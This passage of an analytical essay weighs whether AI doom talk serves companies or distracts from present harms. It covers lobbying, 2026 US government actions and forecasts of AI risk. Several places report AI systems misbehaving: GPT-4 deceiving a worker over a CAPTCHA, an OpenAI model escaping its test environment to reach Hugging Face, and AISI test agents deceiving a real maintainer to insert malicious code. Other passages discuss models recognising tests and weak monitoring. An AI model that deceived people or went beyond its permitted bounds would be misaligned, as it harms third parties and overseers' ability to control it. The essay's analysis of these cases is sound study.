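If the accumulative account is right, anyone who cares only about extinction has a reason to deal with some present harms. But it gives them less reason to deal with the harms Osborne lists. The scenario depends on manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights, and Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. It is hard to see how pirated novels would contribute to the collapse of civilisation, for example. Moderation jobs that cause PTSD should be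 improved whether or not they have any link to human extinction.

### Concern without dominance

In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, Loi and colleagues say that the organisation takes both current and long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) as the sole focus. They grant that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but argue that in practice this does not happen under longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

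Their reason is that when a calculation counts trillions of future lives, even a tiny chance of a catastrophe that would prevent them outweighs any harm to people now, such as a data worker's injury, however certain that harm is. Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities come from polls of experts, not observed frequencies, and that the calculation leaves out rights and dignity because nobody can put a number on them.

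This is a good objection to relying on the calculation alone. But people can fear extinction without being longtermists. Someone who counts only people alive today, and gives rights independent weight, may still think a small chance of everyone dying deserves a lot of attention. Loi and colleagues challenge that view only where they question the probabilities.

They also suggest that longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster. For example, human rights violations could erode democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as catastrophe through misaligned AI, but they don't estimate the probability of either and concede that the claim of bias needs more research. Their argument is similar to Kasirzadeh's account and has the same gap in evidence.

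AlgorithmWatch instead wants assessments of how AI systems affect people's rights, and investigations of data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI. None of this requires anyone to stop working on extinction. The paper nevertheless ends by saying that the issue is "not whether humanity survives an abstract future intelligence" but how people govern the systems they are already building. That is hard to reconcile with taking long-term risks seriously. A regulator could accept the rest of the position and still assign some staff to catastrophic risks, with the number depending on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

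## Do AI companies gain from talk of doom?

Osborne and other critics who say that doom talk helps the technology industry may be making up to three claims: that companies benefit from it, that they intend to, and that the benefit includes escaping responsibility for what they do now. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. A company that sells burglar alarms will probably sell more if it warns the public about burglars, but it may believe the warning, and the warning may be true. If the company also underpays its installers, the warning won't stop a labour inspector from holding it responsible.

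Some critics' arguments do not depend on motive, so proving that an executive is sincere would not refute them. Lennard calls talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for avoiding known harms, whatever the chief executives believe. Ball thinks many people who issue the warnings believe them, but cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who says the warnings may create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". Lennard and Ball still need evidence that companies have escaped something.

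### Advertising and investment

Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction advertise AI's power. Calo made the same argument in 2023.

A well-known story about OpenAI's model GPT-4 shows how such publicity can arise. In 2023 OpenAI described how the model had got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by pretending to have poor eyesight. The story appeared in GPT-4's system card, a document about the model's training, failures and safety tests. Public figures then repeated it, which Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls "the best advertising money can't buy". The article points out that companies publish such cards voluntarily, and that this one left out how people had helped the model with prompts and interventions.

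The story brought OpenAI attention, and leaving out the human help made the model sound more capable than it was. It is less clear whether the story sold anything. A firm choosing a chatbot for its customer service may not want one that is famous for deceiving people. Companies can also sell more directly through the fear of falling behind, which gives people a reason to buy that the prospect of extinction does not. In an interview with the Californian broadcaster KQED, Alex Hanna describes how the industry tells managers that competitors will overtake them, and students that their classmates will outperform them.

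Doom talk may work better on investors. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI agents impress them. An investor could reason that a system able to overpower humanity could also do most paid work. But Swoboda and colleagues' objection applies here too, since the success of ChatGPT can explain the investment without doom talk. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell during the warnings of September 2026. The fall counts against the simplest version of the claim, though other news also moves share prices, and a few bad days on the stock market are weak evidence about private investment.

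In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He compares this to an Anthropic report on AI agents that improve themselves beyond human control, and calls such publicity "doom trolling". He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work and use all their resources to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* draws a similar conclusion from the warnings, and asks why private companies have so much power over humanity's future.

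In his dilemma, Newport gives little weight to a third possibility, that a company believes the danger is real but expects its rivals to carry on without it. Such a company might think it can do more good by staying in the race, developing safety methods and influencing the law. This reasoning is suspiciously convenient, since a company seeking profit would do the same things anyway, but people can sincerely believe convenient things. Checking whether the company supports rules that would cost it money is a better test than guessing at its beliefs.

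Newport also wants AI companies to act like normal makers of consumer products and say they do not intend to cause existential damage. But American carmakers must report a safety defect to the regulator within five working days of finding it, and recall the vehicles. The Ford example therefore supports requiring AI companies to disclose and fix dangers, rather than keep quiet about them as tobacco companies did for decades.

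### Who counts as an expert

Companies may also gain influence by appearing to be the only ones who understand AI. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. He quotes Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

Doom talk could help companies if it convinces legislators that only a few firms understand the technology. Legislators who believe this are more likely to let those firms draft the rules, and a sociologist who studies data work may struggle to get a hearing. But people who gain expertise in the industry can also use it against the industry. Ball complains that a BBC presenter had no critical questions for Geoffrey Hinton, who had called a more than 10 per cent risk of extinction "not unreasonable".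 Hinton had already left Google, so deference to him did not obviously help the company.

Ball's September article also describes how doom talk can shift blame. An OpenAI model that should have stayed in a sealed test environment got out and accessed Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Many reports said the model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell instead blames OpenAI's poor security. She points out that the safeguards that normally prevent hacking were off, and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

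This is the most direct connection these critics draw between doom talk and escaping responsibility. Reports of a "rogue" AI can make a company's mistake sound like a natural disaster. But to show that OpenAI benefited, a critic would need to find a regulator, court or customer that treated the company more gently because of the wording. Some people instead responded to the incident by calling for tighter control of AI companies.

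### Warnings from people with little to sell

Many academics signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and in September 2026 several people inside the industry issued warnings that embarrassed their employers. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who remained at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

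*‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (Wright, 2026) reports two more warnings that followed on 14 September. Bilal Chughtai announced his departure from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on safety, and wrote that "we might be running out of time" to avoid a catastrophe. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that models are getting so good at recognising tests that researchers are losing the ability to find out how the models would behave if they didn't recognise a test.

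These people have interests too. Chughtai now works for BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people to make AI beneficial and society more resilient, and worry about AI probably brings it applicants. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, observes that alarm earns attention and praise, which encourage people to become more alarmist. It adds that someone who persuades lawmakers to burden AI developers can then sell those developers help with compliance. But none of these motives is a reason to help Anthropic or Google sell chatbots. Accusing a company of gambling with people's lives is a poor way to advertise it, and Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith.

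A researcher's sincerity in resigning is not evidence that the chief executive is sincere. Within days of Coxon's announcement, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Coxon's resignation explains the timing at least as well, since it put the executives under pressure to respond. They could also have had commercial reasons, because an agreed slowdown might let the leading companies spend less on racing each other while keeping their lead.

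### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. Critics of doom talk often have in mind a version in which large companies call for strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. A safety test that costs $10 million is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would ruin a startup with $10 million. In May 2023 Altman gave these critics a good example when he told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models.

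The rules that American governments have since adopted mostly spare small developers. SB 53, California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk, requires the biggest AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* puts the threshold at $500 million in revenue. The voluntary federal framework of 2026 leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). These include Kimi K3 and Qwen, Chinese competitors of the leading American systems. The rules would therefore serve OpenAI or Anthropic poorly if either had wanted to burden its rivals.

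Much of the industry has instead lobbied for fewer or weaker rules. Soon after Altman's testimony, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU not to treat general-purpose models such as its own as high-risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

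Anthropic has sometimes supported AI safety rules that other large companies resisted. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress, opposed SB 53, but Anthropic (2025) endorsed it, though it said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports a similar split over a proposal that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Such duties burden a company less if it already does much of the required work, so they may burden Anthropic less than a competitor, but they would still apply to Anthropic.

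According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), President Trump held back an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to review new AI models, because he was concerned that it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar until March, reportedly helped persuade him. Sacks dropped his opposition once the review period was cut to 30 days. The industry thus got a weaker rule because of Trump's concern about innovation rather than any fear of AI doom.

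### What the US government did in 2026

If fear makes governments defer to AI companies, the Trump administration should have become more lenient as it grew more worried. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. They changed course after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws.

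On 2 June, Trump signed the revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to measure models' hacking abilities with classified tests and to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and companies formally kept control of their releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the order broadly continues the government's voluntary approach and that gaps will remain if major developers decline to take part.

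Ten days later the government took that control away from Anthropic. On 12 June it ordered the company to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most advanced models, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut the models down for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

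Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that other companies' public models could find the same software flaws, and that recalling models for such a reason would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

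The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the most likely basis was a 2018 export control law, which the Commerce Department often uses to stop sales of computer chips to particular Chinese customers. The government had never before applied that power to every foreigner in the world. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing system, because the government acted after the model's release and without agreed standards.

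Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on these and future models. The department said it could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It had to wait until July for approval to release it widely.

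Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. No company has to join the framework, but every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. He considers the two main kinds of AI regulation in President Biden's 2023 order small by comparison. In October, Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026) for the legal publication Lawfare. The administration still hadn't published the framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in an industry that had bet heavily on Trump now wished for a return to Biden-style regulation.

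This looks much more like control than deference, though fear may not have been the only reason for it. In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Some observers suspected the June order continued this feud, but the administration's allies denied this. The request to OpenAI suggests the government wanted more control over leading AI companies generally.

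Even government control can bring AI companies publicity. While OpenAI was waiting for approval, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales, but if Calo is right about how such warnings sound to buyers, the comparison also advertised its models.

However, the officials who acted in June feared hacking and said little about extinction. September is a more direct test of doom talk, and the companies gained little then from the Trump administration or the Chinese government. Wright reports that both flatly dismissed the executives' call for a slowdown. Congress took the warnings more seriously. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes a bipartisan AI safety bill that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating,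 largely because of Coxon's resignation.

In an older essay, *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, calls the extinction threat nonsense but worries that talk of it will lead governments to overregulate and stifle the economy. People who agree that doom talk is baseless can thus disagree about whether it helps companies. So far, the American record fits Lewis's prediction of tighter control better than the claim that governments will defer to companies, though it doesn't settle whether the rules go too far, as he complains.

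### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model under the draft only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model.

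"Imminent" is the most restrictive word here. Suppose testers found that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Nobody would know whether or when anyone would try it, so the government might struggle to prove that deaths were imminent. By the time it had proof, the company could have released the model to millions of people.

The draft would also let AI companies pay the independent evaluators who test their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That would forbid outright bribes, but an evaluator hoping for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products.

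Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, already before Congress, and thinks that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. He argues that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, when the government has just withdrawn two models by letter. Anthropic has an obvious interest in having a judge review any further letter of this kind, but so does anyone who worries about arbitrary power. Conner, who wants stronger federal rules for advanced AI, also asks for judicial review. The high threshold for blocking a model is harder to defend than the judge's role.

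The leaked bill also seems at odds with Anthropic's earlier public statements. Rozen (2026) reports in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* that in June the company urged Congress not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. The bill would override some state laws while giving the federal government only a narrow power to intervene. Anthropic replied that the bill represented sensible proposals it had been advocating since June.

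This is good evidence that a company known for its warnings can use the influence they bring to seek a law that suits it. It also shows that AI safety advocates are likely to object. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some were "viscerally angry", and that the company agreed to rewrite part of the bill within days of the leak. Many of these advocates take catastrophic risk very seriously, so in this case people worried about doom made it harder for an AI company to get the law it wanted.

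### Have companies escaped responsibility for present harms?

The American government has been lenient about two harms on Osborne's list. It backed OpenAI's copyright defence and tried to end the lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines. But the reasons it gave, such as economic competition and national security, were unrelated to extinction.

Doom talk could still have contributed indirectly. Someone who believes that AI might overpower humanity will probably also believe that it could win wars, and a government that believes this has a reason to protect the companies that build it. But people can also believe in AI's military value without hearing an extinction warning. To tell whether doom talk played a part, a historian would need evidence of what officials said to each other before they intervened.

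AI companies could gain from talk of doom more directly through federal legislation. Bullock considers the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework so far for the safety of advanced AI, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws. If it overrode state rules on discriminatory hiring software, for example, companies would be accepting duties about catastrophes in exchange for fewer duties about present harms. Lawmakers afraid of extinction might agree to an exchange they would otherwise refuse.

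However, the industry wanted to be free of state AI laws well before the fears of 2026. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of the ban had argued mainly that conflicting state rules would slow American companies and help China. Doom talk may give them a second chance, but as of early December Congress had not passed such a bargain.

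## Is the feared catastrophe credible?

Anyone who calls doom talk a mere distraction is making a claim about how likely the catastrophe is, just as people call a fire alarm a distraction from a lesson only if they think there is no fire.

### How the answer depends on the probability

Suppose a government can spend a sum of money either on reducing AI's present harms or on preventing extinction from AI. The first option would save 1,000 lives. The second would lower the chance of extinction by a hundredth of its value, for example from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. Both effects are invented to illustrate the choice. The table counts only the eight billion people alive today.

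| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by lowering the chance by a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 800 million | 8 million |
| 1 per cent | 80 million | 800,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 80 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 0.08 |

Preventing extinction saves more lives on average than dealing with present harms if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 80,000, and fewer if it is below.

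*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 *Noema* essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so the size of the chance makes no difference. The table avoids this problem because eight billion deaths is a finite loss, so the answer changes as the chance falls.

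A milder version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Nobody can tell from past cases whether the chance of an event that has never happened is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, yet in the table that difference decides where the money goes. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think that multiplying loss by probability works badly for runaway AI because people can't prove or disprove such a scenario and can only judge how plausible it is. This is a serious problem for tiny probabilities, because if a one-in-a-billion guess were enough to claim the money, anyone could claim it by imagining a bigger disaster.

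The Pascal's wager objection is much weaker against someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, let alone at more than 10 per cent, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic did in September. Homeowners reasonably buy insurance against fires that have well under a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year.

Richards and colleagues also point out that people spend little on deflecting asteroids, although an impact could wipe out humanity. But an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in the next century is about 1 in a million. The comparison justifies spending little on AI risk only if extinction from AI is about as unlikely, which is the point in dispute.

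### Rising capability

The argument for expecting a catastrophe has four steps. First, AI systems become better than people at things that bring power, such as research, hacking and persuasion. Second, some of these systems are misaligned. Third, the misaligned ones become able to do damage on a huge scale. Finally, people fail to notice or stop them in time.

There is plenty of evidence that capability is rising quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, divides the growth in effective computing power into three parts. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies invest about 2.5 times as much in it, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Ten years at that rounded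 rate would multiply it by 10 billion.

That would not make AI 10 billion times as capable. If every new ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, tenfold growth brings only steady progress. Investment can't keep growing at this rate for long either. If an industry spent $500 billion this year and increased its spending 2.5-fold every year, in six years it would be spending about as much as the world economy produces.

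But what AI can already do would become cheap even if investment stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They think almost anyone could eventually afford to use AI for feats such as proving a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, or finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

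Progress could speed up further if AI systems take over AI research. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

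METR was less reassuring by November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### The November forecast

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. On 10 November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast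 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much.

The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, then extrapolated from this and other data in several ways. Most of the simple projections had the superhuman researcher arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their more detailed model, restricted to simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

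There are good reasons not to put too much weight on these dates. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred in November. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but a model that fitted the November evidence so badly may be wrong again.

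The group has also overestimated the pace of AI progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. That gap is too small to support the view that the whole scenario is fantasy.

Outsiders also can't check the main evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecast therefore relies heavily on METR's interpretation of Anthropic's secret data.

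Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are sceptical. Forecasts of when AI will outdo human researchers don't settle whether disaster will follow, since a very capable system might do what people want.

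### Misalignment and the British test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, accidentally produced some of the best evidence so far that capable systems do not always do what people want. It had set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

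Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models stayed within bounds in all 44 of their runs.

AISI asks readers to interpret the incident cautiously. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the conditions differed from public use of these models. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable without going out of bounds. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI could not be sure whether the agents had treated those people as real or as part of a fictional test.

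That last uncertainty matters because deceiving an imaginary person harms nobody. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore replayed the scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. AISI (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the test.

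Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company had an obvious interest in describing it more mildly, so its verdict deserves some weight.

AISI thinks the agents acted as they did to complete the task it had set them, and none of this is evidence that an AI is secretly planning to overthrow humanity. But many extinction scenarios don't require an AI that hates humanity, only one that pursues an ordinary goal by means its users would forbid, and the agents did roughly that on a small scale.

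A separate AISI analysis of hacking tests offers some encouragement. AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not consistently do so more often. It infers that the details of training, and not just raw capability, shape this behaviour. If so, developers can reduce it. The difference between Mythos 5 and the five models that stayed within bounds fits this view, though with so few runs, chance could explain part of the difference.

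### The means to do damage

A misaligned system that can only write text to one user is unlikely to kill many people, because it would need weapons, control over machines or people willing to act for it. Mythos 5 belongs to a line of models with unprecedented hacking ability, and the agents in the British test tried to manipulate people. Biological weapons are another possible route, and Anthropic assesses the danger from them separately.

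Even so, it would take far more than malicious code to cause human extinction. A cyberattack that cut off electricity and water might kill millions, but it would not reach everyone on the world's farms and islands and in its mountain villages. Extinction would probably require an engineered disease, a nuclear war or a long period in which AI systems ran most of the world's economy and weapons. Nobody has shown that a present-day AI system could bring about any of these by itself.

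If AI systems took permanent control and left people alive but without any say in their future, that would also be an existential catastrophe. It might be easier to bring about than extinction, especially if companies and governments handed over control voluntarily because the systems were useful.

### Failure to correct

Even a very capable misaligned system would pose little danger if people could reliably detect it and switch it off. In the British test, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within about an hour. But the team found the problem through general monitoring, because nobody was watching the agents while they worked. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agents from succeeding, and an agent that lied better might have persuaded the maintainer.

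Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains in detail why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause such a catastrophe. In August the company raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence might still support the lower rating. The limitations listed in the report include the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, either of which could make a dangerous model look safe.

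In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on material that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

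The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Their conclusion was still awkward for the company, which suggests the veto power did not soften it much.

Their reasoning also makes the finding of low risk less reassuring than it sounds. If today's models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, the risk will rise as their capabilities improve unless safeguards improve too.

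### Human checkpoints

In their *Noema* essay, Richards and colleagues accept that extinction by a superintelligent AI is possible but consider it extremely unlikely. They reject the common argument that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out a less intelligent one. In the late Devonian period, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction. Many of the animals that died out were surely more intelligent than plants.

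This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence inevitably leads to conquest. But it is not very reassuring, because the plants had neither intelligence nor hostile intentions. They did the damage as a by-product of growing, and a powerful AI might do similar damage as a by-product of pursuing some other goal.

Richards and colleagues also argue that one species usually drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and that AI cannot currently do any of these on its own. People mine the metals, make the chips and run the power stations that AI needs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if the whole chain of production were automated, and robots are improving far more slowly than software. Each big step towards such an economy, and each step towards autonomous weapons of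 mass destruction, would give people a chance to intervene.

A superintelligence's dependence on people is real, and it is the best reason to doubt the scenarios in which one kills everyone soon after it appears. But that dependence protects people's freedom much less than their lives. Farmers depend on their cows and look after them, but the cows don't decide what happens to the farm. An AI that needed workers could bribe, deceive or threaten them, and it might need far fewer than eight billion.

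Checkpoints also help only if people use them. AISI had allowed internet access in its tests because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. If an institute that exists to study dangerous AI can miss a checkpoint, so can a company racing its competitors.

Richards and colleagues also argue that AI researchers can't really believe in the danger, since most of them carry on working and would not want governments to bomb data centres. This argument was weak even in 2023, because people often carry on with things they believe to be dangerous, such as smoking. It is weaker now that Lifland and colleagues and Christiano have called for a pause and several researchers resigned in September.

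### Models without goals of their own

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that humanity was now in "the singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control them. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reply in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) that today's systems do neither.

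Their first reason is that a model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. The OpenAI models that broke into the platform Hugging Face that month learned nothing from doing so. Making a model smarter takes another training run, with new data, thousands of chips and people to start it.

This is true of a single model, but an AI company can still improve its models quickly. If this year's model writes the code and designs the experiments for next year's, the process improves itself even though no model changes while running. Riemer and Peter accept that models help to produce training data and write software, but stress that people still initiate the work. METR's estimate suggests that AI already does enough of this work to speed up progress considerably, at least at one company. People will have less control over the process if they approve each step without being able to check it.

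Riemer and Peter also argue that AI systems have no goals of their own. Even when an agent works on a task for hours, its goal is stored in a file outside the model, and the agent can't act without software that feeds the goal back into the model at every step.

It is hard to see why an agent would be safe just because its goal comes from outside. A guided missile has no desires and people choose its target, but it will still destroy the wrong building if someone enters the wrong coordinates. In the British test, AISI supplied the goal but did not ask for the deception. The argument works better against scenarios in which an AI becomes conscious and starts to resent people, but concerns about misalignment do not depend on an AI having consciousness or feelings. Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the academic papers they reviewed did tie loss of control to traits such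 as consciousness, sentience or moral sentiment. One of those papers stipulates that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality.

Finally, Riemer and Peter deny that there is a single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake people. AI systems already far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that any child can do. This unevenness might prevent a takeover if a system that was brilliant at hacking kept making elementary mistakes elsewhere. But a system that could design a lethal virus would be dangerous even if it was worse than people at many other tasks.

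Like Melanie Mitchell, Riemer and Peter blame OpenAI's poor security for the Hugging Face incident. They still ask for guardrails and better governance, which someone who feared extinction could also ask for.

### What physics rules out

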